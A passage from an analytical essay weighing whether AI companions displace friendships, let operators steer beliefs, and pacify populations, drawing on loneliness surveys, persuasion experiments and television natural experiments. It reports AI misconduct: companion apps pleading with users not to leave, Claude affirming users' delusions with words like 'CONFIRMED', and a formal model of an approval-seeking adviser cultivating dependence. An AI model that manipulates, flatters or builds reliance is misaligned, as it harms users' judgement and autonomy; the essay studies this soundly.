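Users who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with chatbots also tended to have lower well-being. Confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being, and the researchers suspect chatbots differ because they can't confide in return and may respond poorly to emotional conversations. But the sensitive topics included distress, substance use and suicidal thinking. People with serious troubles have more of these things to disclose, so their troubles may explain both the disclosure and the lower well-being.

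Yang says that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A one-time survey can't show this, because it doesn't measure how lonely the same people were before they started using AI.

### Following people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers check whether a change in one thing comes before a change in another. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year.

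Researchers found that social chatbot use and loneliness influenced each other, but each direction of influence appeared on a different measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, a rise in chatbot use predicted a later rise in loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a fall in connection.

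The broader measure is probably more relevant to premise 3. If chatbots were replacing friends, heavy users should eventually feel less connected to people in general, and Folk and Dunn didn't detect this. But a stable measure is slow to change, so it might miss a small loss over a few months. The single question could detect such a loss sooner, but a bad week could also change someone's answer.

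Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Following the same people across surveys removes confounding from stable traits such as introversion, but not from events that change both chatbot use and loneliness, such as a divorce or a move to another city. If someone turns to a chatbot for comfort after a divorce and feels the full loneliness only later, the chatbot will seem to have caused it.

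Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland examined companion users' mental health and social lives over two years. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the researchers think companions can comfort users at first but later pull them away from important relationships. Users seemed to grow more reliant on their companions in stages similar to those of human couples. This pattern is what we would expect if companions displace human relationships, but these users chose to have companions, so other differences between them and non-users may help explain it.

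### Less human contact as the explanation

Zhang and colleagues tested displacement most directly, by asking people how much time they spent with others in person. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. The study isn't fully independent of the paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, because both came from Yang's laboratory and recruited Character.AI users through the website Prolific.

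The researchers used a mediation analysis, which divides an association into a part that runs through some third factor and a part that doesn't. In simplified form, they fitted two equations:

H = d·X + other terms

W = b·H + c·X + other terms

X is a person's engagement with chatbots at the second survey, H is time spent with people in person, and W is well-being. The other terms adjust for factors such as age and relationship status. The second equation also adjusts for earlier engagement and earlier well-being. The product d × b is the part of the association between chatbot engagement and well-being that is accounted for by time spent with people in person, and c is the rest.

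For intensity of chatbot use, d was −0.17 and b was about 0.15, both in standard deviations, so their product is roughly −0.02. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced human contact. The figures for companionship use and self-disclosure were nearly the same.

Zhang and colleagues' coefficients for intensity imply that lower in-person contact explained only between a quarter and a third of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, although the researchers conclude that it was the main explanation. The rest of the link, c, was −0.06. They presumably discounted c because it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074), but −0.06 is still a better estimate than zero, even though it is uncertain.

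A mediation analysis also cannot show which way causes run. The researcher assumes an order of causes, and the analysis estimates how large each step would be if that order were right. The order is open to doubt here because Zhang and colleagues measured human contact only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use and well-being. A woman who moves to a new city for work might see fewer people, talk to her chatbot more as a result and be less happy. Her data would fit the equations as well as those of a woman who saw her friends less because she used a chatbot.

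If the first survey had measured human contact, the researchers could have checked whether heavy users went on to lose it. Randomly assigning people to chatbots would help more. But the amount of human contact still wouldn't be randomly assigned, so other factors could still confound its apparent effect on well-being.

The second survey also lost 63% of the original participants, largely because they had left Prolific. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used the chatbots less intensely than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured but could not correct for any others.

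A year later, about a quarter of those who returned, 108 people, had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used the chatbots intensely at the start were more likely to use them for companionship later, whether or not that had been their original purpose. A person can thus end up with a companion without looking for one, which would make any displacement harder to notice.

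### Who seems to do well

Averages may hide users who benefit. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for different types of user among 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes. Three-quarters named a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT as their companion. The researchers grouped people statistically by how useful they found the AI, how close they felt to it, how enriching and well coordinated the relationship seemed, and how much they thought the AI could feel.

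| Type of user | Share | Loneliness (1–7) | Felt closeness and care (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |

The people most attached to their AI were the least lonely, and those who treated it most like an object were the loneliest. If AI companions simply displaced human relationships, we would expect the reverse. Even the intimate-bonded group was on average undecided about whether the AI could feel anything, so the attached users hadn't deceived themselves about what they were talking to.

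Still, a person's type accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness, against 34% of the variation in felt closeness and care. The 34% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the types were defined partly by closeness to the AI, and participants were then asked how talking to the AI affected their feelings of closeness. The intimate-bonded group also contained only about 30 people, and the survey took place only once. Sociable people with plenty of friends may also bond more easily with an AI.

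This would fit the Stanford survey, in which intense users did well if they found the chatbots meaningful but badly if they had few people to confide in. On that reading, companions suit people who already have others to confide in and so need them least. Khazanah Research Institute is more hopeful about isolated people, and lists accessible support for those with small or poor social networks as a benefit of companions.

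These views conflict less than they appear to. An isolated person who uses a companion heavily can have lower well-being than a popular person and still be better off than she would be without it. Whether she is better off depends on what she would otherwise have done with that time, which can't be learned by comparing her with popular users. None of the trials described here set out to recruit isolated people, so they hardly tested the group that the main disagreement is about.

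Some of the benefits users describe would also be hard to get from friends. The Reddit users Huang and colleagues studied valued being able to talk at any hour, anonymously, without fear of judgement and without burdening anyone. A man who talks through his divorce with a chatbot at three in the morning may be sparing a friendship that nightly phone calls would have strained. He may also be losing a chance to let his friends help, which is one way people become close.

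### How much displacement is there?

The experiments and surveys have mostly studied different amounts of use. Users in the Sahandi and Banks sample spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with their companions, or about 47 minutes a day, which is roughly nine times the average in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Researchers therefore have poor evidence about the effects of use heavy enough that it might displace other activities, because the good causal evidence comes from use too light to displace much.

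Over two to four weeks, light use of a chatbot doesn't seem to reduce ordinary adults' or students' contact with other people. It also does little for their loneliness, beyond some relief on the day they use it. Over a year, heavier use is associated with slightly less time spent with people and slightly lower well-being. Some of that association may well be causal, but if so, the effect on a typical user is small.

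Companions most plausibly displace human relationships among people who use them heavily and had few friends to begin with. These people are also the most likely to have turned to a companion because they were already lonely, so the evidence of displacement is weakest for them.

Small effects on individual users could add up to a larger effect on society. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from friends to a chatbot, the friends lose company too, and that enough such losses might reduce participation in social life generally. But that would take a shift across much of the population, and on present evidence many users give up their companions within a year.

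In the most useful experiment, researchers would pay a random half of a group of heavy users to stop using their companions for several months, and record how both halves spent their time. If those who stopped saw more of their friends, the companions had been displacing time with people. It would be evidence against premise 3 if they watched more television instead.

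## Manipulation: how a trusted companion could steer beliefs

A companion can change what someone believes even if she keeps all her friends. The argument's fourth premise is that whoever runs a companion can steer its users' beliefs and choices.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion gives people reasons or evidence they can weigh for themselves. Coercion makes one of their options worse, as when an employer threatens to sack anyone who joins a union. The workers may judge their situation correctly and still give in. Manipulation influences people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement rather than informing it. An estate agent who invents a rival buyer manipulates his client by using her sensible fear of losing the house to rush her.

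That case is easy because the agent lies. It is harder to judge a companion that truthfully tells its user it would be sad if she voted for a certain candidate. Nobody knows how to establish that a chatbot is sad, but suppose this one would be. When a human friend says the same thing, she can usually learn something about the candidate from his sadness. The candidate may have promised to deport him, for example. But if a company made the companion feel this way in order to move votes, its sadness is no evidence about the candidate. The companion's statement sways her only because she doesn't want to hurt it, so the statement is manipulative even though it is true.

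Whether the sentence is manipulative depends on the details. If the candidate had promised to ban companions, the same sentence would describe a real consequence of her vote and would be close to ordinary persuasion. If she knew that the companion turned cold towards users who voted the wrong way, the sentence would be a threat. One way to tell manipulation from persuasion is to ask whether the words would still influence her if she knew why the companion was saying them.

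Users may take such claims more seriously as a relationship goes on. In the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warm models for a month were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious than people who used cold ones. A single conversation made no reliable difference, and most participants still thought AI was not conscious. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps already make emotional appeals of this kind when they answer a goodbye with a plea to stay.

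### The case for worrying about intimacy

Liesl Yearsley ran Cognea, whose platform tens of thousands of developers used to make virtual agents, from 2007 until IBM bought it in 2014. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans* (2017), she wrote that she had expected people to keep their distance from the software. Instead, they talked to automated assistants for longer than to human staff in the same role, and volunteered details of their love lives and even their passwords. "Every behavioral change we at Cognea wanted, we got," she wrote. The company could double sales, or increase use from a few seconds to an hour or more a day. This troubled her enough that Cognea began building in rules to keep the changes positive.

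Yearsley gave no data or comparison groups, and when she wrote the article she was still developing software that could form relationships, so her warning was also good advertising for that software. Her examples concern purchases and time, which are probably easier to change than political beliefs. But Cognea's agents were far cruder than today's language models.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the political version of this argument in a 2023 essay for The Economist. He argued that intimacy is the most effective weapon in a contest for people's minds, and that AI can now mass-produce it. His example was Blake Lemoine, an engineer who lost his job at Google after publicly claiming that one of its chatbots was sentient. Harari asked what else a chatbot could lead people to do if it could lead a man to risk his job. But nobody was using the chatbot to steer Lemoine, and Google, which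 ran it, wanted him to keep quiet.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he predicts that models much more powerful than today's could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any chosen ideology if they knew them over months or years. A ruler could use such models to keep a population loyal under repression that most populations would rebel against. Amodei thinks a personal AI agent would be dramatically more powerful at influencing people than TikTok, which many fear spreads Chinese propaganda. He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also lists AI companies as a danger. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

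Amodei's present-day evidence is "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions while using chatbots, and "AI girlfriends". Both suggest that a chatbot can strongly affect some people. But premise 4 requires an operator to pick a belief in advance and get users to adopt it, and neither example involves that.

### How a relationship could help an operator

Suppose a woman tells her companion that her father died while he was waiting for an operation. The companion's operator now knows which argument about hospitals will affect her most, and when. The companion has been right about recipes and train times, so she has stopped checking what it tells her. One remark about waiting lists won't make her switch parties, but the companion can make a slightly stronger one every week.

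Conversations with a companion are private, so a rival party can't answer what the companion says the way it could answer a public campaign poster. The operator could even have the companion tell two neighbours opposite things.

### A model of control lost through advice

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) describes mathematically how people stop checking advice. He asks whether an AI system that can only give advice is safe, since people are always free to ignore it. His example is driving directions. A driver checks the route at first, but stops because the assistant is usually right. A year later he still wants to go to the same places, but he follows the assistant turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone.

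The model proceeds in rounds and has four main quantities:

- **ε** is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. At 0 she ignores it, and at 1 she does whatever it says.
- **η** is how much a message builds reliance. Flattering messages have a high η.
- **δ** is the share of existing reliance that fades each round.
- **γ** is how much the adviser values a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. A patient adviser has a γ close to 1.

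Reliance then changes by the rule

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

The adviser's objective is approval. In each round it can answer as helpfully as possible, which builds no reliance, or it can cultivate by sending an engaging but slightly less useful message. Cultivating lowers its approval by c in that round. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on the adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher, so each unit of ε adds α to its approval in every later round.

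His main result is that cultivating pays only if the adviser's patience γ exceeds

c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

An adviser whose goal is to win approval will therefore just answer questions in a short relationship but build dependence in a long one, even if gaining power is not one of its goals.

Oberman works through an example with c = 0.1, α = 1, η = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and no fading. The adviser loses 0.1 by cultivating once at the start, but this raises ε by 0.01, which gains it an extra 0.01 in every later round, before discounting. After discounting, these gains total about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 in a session of 16, so cultivating is worthwhile only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds.

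The harm at that threshold is very small. By the same formulas, the adviser in a 16-round session cultivates once and ends up influencing 1% of the user's behaviour. In a relationship with no end, it cultivates for the first 64 rounds and then stops, by which time the user follows its advice about 47% of the time. In Oberman's example, the user values a hard task but the adviser recommends an easy one, so she would give up what she cares about in almost half of all rounds, even though her goals had not changed.

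A safety check at launch would miss this gradual steering, because reliance starts low and no single message has much effect. Oberman finds that a fixed cap on the adviser's influence would limit how much control the person could lose from then on, and that wiping its memory often enough would remove its reason to cultivate the person's reliance. Neither measure would undo earlier steering. Wiping memory is also a poor fit for companions, because memory is a large part of what makes them companions.

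The result depends heavily on how fast reliance fades. If a tenth of it faded each round and Oberman's other numbers stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 1 and no amount of patience would make cultivating it worthwhile. Nobody has measured these quantities in companion users. The model also assumes an adviser that plans perfectly, whereas a trained chatbot might never discover the strategy. The model covers only how often people follow advice. Harari and Amodei most fear changes in what people want, which Oberman leaves to future work.

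### What the persuasion experiments found

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far chatbots can change opinions in a single conversation. They recruited 76,977 British adults across three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models told to argue for one side, and rated it again. The researchers covered 707 issues and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

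Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Techniques that sound more manipulative, such as reframing an issue in terms of the person's own moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

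Knowing about the person made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and the researchers trained others on details such as age, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one. That counts against the idea that disclosure gives an operator great power, although a few questionnaire answers reveal far less than years of confiding in a companion. By contrast, *Tailored to you* (2026) describes earlier research in which ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than unmatched ones.

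Training for persuasion helped more. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind, generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A company that can train a companion to raise engagement could use similar training to change users' opinions, as long as it had some measure of what they believed.

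In a second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The participants included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Some debaters later returned for coaching that let them study the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

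| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

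The AI won mainly by writing more. It sent 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants found the slower AI more human, even though it was less persuasive. Without those limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds.

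Nobody can check claims at that rate, so the technique is hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. The participant learns something if the claims are true and fairly chosen, but she has little defence if they are false. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and how much participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong. An operator who knew this and didn't care about accuracy would be exploiting people by giving them more claims than they could judge.

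### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Those participants were paid to talk to a persuader. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked at ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using a language model to rate each one for its potential to distort the user's view of reality, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions.

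| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values on the AI's advice | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

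Serious cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Problems were also more common in the subjects people discuss with companions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

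In the worst conversations, Claude reinforced what looked like delusions. Users described surveillance by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies, or said that they were prophets or gods, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". The users then built on each confirmation, and most of the conversations that could distort a user's view of reality escalated. In one group of about 50 cases, people ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of their new beliefs. Most of them said they still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

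Sharma and colleagues also cite research that links long exchanges with chatbots to delusional beliefs and real-world harm. It is uncertain which causes which, since people who are becoming psychotic may well talk to chatbots more. Deliberately encouraging delusions in vulnerable people to test this would be unethical, so researchers have to rely partly on simulations, such as one by Williams and colleagues in which a model learned to encourage vulnerable users' harmful wishes.

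This evidence is alarming for psychiatry but only modestly supports premise 4. The most common cause of distortion was flattering agreement with beliefs users already held, while outright invention was rare. A chatbot that agrees with one man that his neighbours are spying on him, and with another that he is a prophet, isn't leading them towards a common belief. To steer people, an operator would have to make the chatbot agree selectively. That is technically plausible, and users might not object, since conversations with a potential for distortion received more favourable ratings than average, as did those in which people had adopted a false belief.

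The researchers looked at single conversations, so they may have missed gradual changes and later regrets. Their figures also come from Anthropic's analysis of its own product, and rates may differ in apps built for companionship.

### Does a relationship add to persuasion?

In the persuasion experiments, people talked to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 paper and point to evidence that political text messages can be unusually effective when friends send them. An AI companion might have the same advantage, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

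Sharma and colleagues offer the best hint from real use. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more common when the user was attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. But the distortion may come first, because someone who is coming to believe in a secret mission may grow attached to an AI that agrees with them when no one else does.

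Users may also trust a companion in more than one way. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which tested the effects of a chatbot's warmth, measured emotional trust separately from trust in the chatbot's competence, and found that one was associated with more persuasion and the other with less. A user who is fond of her companion therefore won't necessarily believe what it tells her about tax policy.

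A relationship could matter more for the opportunities to persuade that it provides. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the amount of persuasion people encounter varies far more than the persuasiveness of messages, and that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes being argued with. Companion users already spend that much time with the chatbot. Those in Sahandi and Banks's survey averaged about 47 minutes a day, and an operator would need only a small part of that time to try to persuade them.

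### Do the effects last, and do they amount to loyalty?

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the later project, researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

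Those figures suggest that a small part of the effect lasts. If 40% of it survived each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but about 14% did. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. But a companion can repeat itself, and if ten conversations each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points, the total would be 19 points. Just as possibly, later conversations add less because the user has already heard the arguments or is tired of them. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

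A nineteen-point shift on one policy would still not make someone loyal. A loyal citizen supports a ruler across many issues, including new ones, even when she loses something by it. The experiments measured agreement with particular statements just after participants had heard one side. Amodei describes a much larger effect, in which people accept repression they would otherwise resist.

Chatbots can get people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour, such as signing a real petition with a name and email address, in a study of 14,779 British adults. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, that research also found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations dense with information are less effective at producing political action. An operator therefore can't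 assume that the best method for changing opinions will also get people to protest, or stop them from protesting. A ruler who only wants a quiet population may not need to change anyone's mind, since governments can also distract people.

### Rival companions and prior beliefs

Sceptics can argue that no single operator will control every companion. If one company's companion praises a candidate, another's can criticise him, and a suspicious user can ask both. People also already hold beliefs from their parents, work and experience. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that existing attitudes and limited attention have always made lasting changes in mass opinion difficult, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

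Warning people beforehand may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which randomly chosen participants saw a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds. The warning gave some protection. In earlier research, labelling a message as AI-generated didn't reduce its effect, so it may matter what else people learn about a chatbot.

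These limits apply in a country with several companies, a free press and users who compare answers. But competition doesn't protect everyone equally. If half of a population uses a companion that favours one party and half uses one that favours the other, their effects may cancel out in the election while each still steers its own users. Someone attached to a particular companion is also less likely to ask a rival for a second opinion. Companies could also share interests, such as defeating a law that would restrict them all.

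Amodei doubts that countermeasures would work without a comparably powerful AI on the other side. He argues that even a balance between countries might not help, because each government could still control its own population. A government that licensed every companion in the country would have no rivals there. People's prior beliefs would still be an obstacle, but a weaker one with each generation that had grown up talking to those companions.

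## Pacification: do entertained and comforted people resist less?

The argument's fifth premise is that comforted or absorbed people resist less. A ruler can manage without loyal citizens if most people are too comfortable or too busy to oppose him. Most of the evidence below concerns television, which prompted the same worry long before chatbots existed.

### From bread and circuses to television

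Early in the second century, the Roman poet Juvenal complained that a people who had once handed out military commands now longed for only two things, bread and circuses. The phrase has come to mean keeping a population obedient with food and games. In Juvenal's poem, though, the people stopped caring about public affairs after they lost their votes, so the games amused them once their power was gone but didn't cause them to lose it.

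Huxley's rulers in *Brave New World* use pleasure to stay in power. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought pleasure could protect the existing order without anyone planning it. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that people who got cars and televisions from that order came to want only what it could supply, and so had no reason to demand a different one. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), the American media critic Neil Postman argued that television was turning news, religion and elections into entertainment, and that the public was losing the ability to follow a serious argument as a result. The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Bowling Alone* (2000), partly blamed television for the decline of American clubs and associations.

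### Four mechanisms

These writers had different mechanisms in mind. Suppose a city doubles its bus fares, and a passenger who would once have joined the protest stays at home with her AI companion. Talking to it may have used up her time. It may have cheered her up so much that the fares no longer bother her. She may pay less attention to politics and not have heard about the increase. Or she may have the time to protest, know about the increase and be angry about it, but have lost touch with the friends who would have asked her to come.

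Of these mechanisms, lack of time is the least convincing explanation for missing a march, which takes an afternoon. It more plausibly keeps people from the work that makes marches possible, since running a tenants' association can take an evening a week for years. The effects would also differ in how long they last. A grievance can return as soon as the comfort stops, but someone who cancels her subscription may still have nobody to march with.

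### West German television in East Germany

Most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance kept it from most people in the Dresden district, in the south-east. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this difference as a natural experiment to study how West German television affected support for the communist regime. The data came from a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, which a state youth institute conducted between November 1988 and February 1989.

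Viewers and non-viewers supported the regime to about the same degree. But people who chose to watch Western television may have been more critical of the regime to begin with, so Kern and Hainmueller compared regions instead. Among people who answered the question, about 98% of those outside Dresden watched at least occasionally, against 32% in Dresden. In its simplest form, the method divides the regional difference in support by the regional difference in viewing:

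effect of watching = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

The denominator is about 0.66, so a regional gap of 0.14 points in support would imply that watching raised support by about 0.21 points among people whose viewing depended on the signal. This estimate is valid only if Dresden was otherwise similar to the rest of the country. Kern and Hainmueller compared the districts' housing, pollution, crime and votes in the 1946 elections, and found nothing unusual about Dresden.

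After adjustment for personal characteristics, watching West German television raised support by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, which the study reports as an increase of 11% to 15%. These percentages depend on where the scale starts. With answers coded from 1 to 4, as in the study's tables, the effects are 7% to 9% of the average score.

The survey also suggests why support rose. Watching Western television made people more satisfied with their leisure options, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. It may also have made them slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because they saw its crime and unemployment, but this effect was smaller and less certain. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that East Germans watched it mainly to escape a dull life, which made the regime easier to tolerate. This supports the grievance mechanism.

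East Germans who applied to leave for West Germany risked losing their jobs, so applications are a better sign of discontent than answers to a state questionnaire. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without West German television averaged 6.03 new applications per 1,000 residents a year, against 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception. The comparison covered only 16 counties, and television can't be the whole explanation, because East Berlin had reception and still had the second-highest rate of the eight districts in 1988.

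East German officials noticed the effect too. When residents of Weissenberg illegally installed a satellite dish, local officials begged the state to leave it alone, reporting that people had become much more content and that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn the application. The officials may have exaggerated, since they had to live among the viewers. But people were also willing to fight for television. In Marienberg, an order to remove a dish that served 4,000 households led to massive protests. The authorities lifted nearly all restrictions on private satellite dishes in August 1988.

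### What happened in 1989

In the survey, 78% of respondents largely or fully agreed that they felt closely attached to East Germany. The Berlin Wall fell nine months after the survey ended.

*A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television* (Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, 2015) found that access to West German television made no detectable difference to the chance of a protest in East Germany. If television had pacified people, there should have been fewer protests where they could watch it. The researchers collected 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990 from police and secret police records and published histories, as they explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They adjusted for more than 20 characteristics of each county. Kern had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier article, which The Monkey Cage's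 *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) describes.

The researchers were mainly testing the opposite idea, that Western news helped the protests to spread. There is some evidence for this. Grdešić's *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990* examined the timing of broadcasts and protests, and found that West German coverage of protests was associated with more protest in the first phase of the revolution. News may have encouraged people while entertainment calmed them, leaving no difference overall. If so, the lack of a difference is less reassuring about AI companions, because the operator of a companion can decide what it talks about, whereas East Germany's rulers couldn't remove the news from West German television.

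Personal contact may have mattered more than broadcasting. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff's *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes* examines an earlier East German uprising, in June 1953, which people on both sides blamed on an American radio station in Berlin. It found no evidence that the station's broadcasts had spread the protests, and its results suggest that social ties did much to spread them. Stegmann (2018) studied a 1972 policy that made some East German districts easier for West Germans to visit than others. The districts with fewer restrictions received more visits and later had more protest. Visitors may have changed people's values without helping anyone to organise, so this is weaker evidence that social ties spread protest. Still, if people mobilise mainly through others they know, an AI companion that displaced friendships would do more to prevent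 protest than one that only kept its users amused.

### Entertainment in Italy

West German television mixed entertainment with news, but the early channels of Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset network devoted about 90% of their airtime to light entertainment and films and had no news programmes until 1991. In 1985 they reached roughly half of all Italians. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) used differences in reception caused by the terrain to compare municipalities that received a good signal early with similar ones that got one later.

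When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party, Forza Italia, won about one percentage point more of the vote in municipalities with early access to Mediaset, his commercial television network. The effect lasted for five elections.

People whose area received the channels before they were ten were, as adults, 14.7 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10.5 points less likely to belong to an association for each standard deviation of extra signal strength. About 35% of all respondents were interested in politics, and a similar share belonged to an association. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on interest could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 24 points. People who were older when the channels arrived showed no clear loss of political interest or association membership, so the results support the attention and ties mechanisms only for children.

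Even so, losing interest in politics evidently didn't make Italian viewers passive or content with their politicians. Turnout didn't fall in places with early access. People there were about 6 points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, and in 2013 their municipalities gave extra support to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party.

An audience drawn in by entertainment could later be steered politically. Viewers aged 55 or over in 1985 were about 17 points more likely to watch Mediaset's news once it existed, and that news strongly favoured Berlusconi. By his own account, he had no plans to enter politics until 1992 or 1993. A company could likewise build an audience for a companion with no political purpose in mind, then find a political use for it later.

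### Television and village life in Indonesia

Putnam's concern about clubs and associations is hard to test in America, where people chose how much television to watch. In rural Java, mountains between villages and transmitters partly determine how many channels people can receive. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) uses data from more than 600 villages to compare those that could receive more channels with those that could receive fewer.

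With each extra channel, people spent about 14 more minutes a day watching television and listening to the radio. Villages also had about 7% fewer social groups, or roughly 12 fewer in a typical village with 179. Neighbourhood associations, savings groups and school committees were among the worst affected. The average adult took part in about 4% fewer kinds of social activity, and people reported less trust in others. This is the best evidence here for the time and ties mechanisms, although the fall in trust suggests that lost time was not the only cause.

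Olken estimates that each additional minute a day reduced the number of kinds of activity by 0.30%. Companion users in Sahandi and Banks's survey averaged 47 minutes a day, which would mean about 14% fewer kinds of activity if AI companions had the same effect. This is a very rough guess, because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the minutes and that none of them replace time spent watching television.

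Olken also had an unusually good test of whether weaker social ties help those in power. All of the villages were building a road with public money, and officials had to account for the spending at open meetings. Fewer people attended these meetings where television reception was better, but just as many people spoke, they were as likely to discuss corruption, and officials stole no more. Perhaps the people who stayed at home would not have spoken anyway. Participation can therefore fall without officials stealing more, at least when a core of active villagers remains.

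### Distraction in China

People may not look for forbidden news even when they can get it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. The experiment involved 1,400 students, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*. Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information.

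Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to visit foreign news sites for four months, and these students kept reading politically sensitive news afterwards. The American Economic Association reports that they became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave China.

The students' initial lack of interest fits the attention mechanism, but it wasn't very deep if four months of encouragement could overcome it. The experiment also doesn't show that entertainment caused this lack of interest, because students who had grown up with censorship may not have known what they were missing. An AI companion could give millions of people the same encouragement, or it could never raise the subject.

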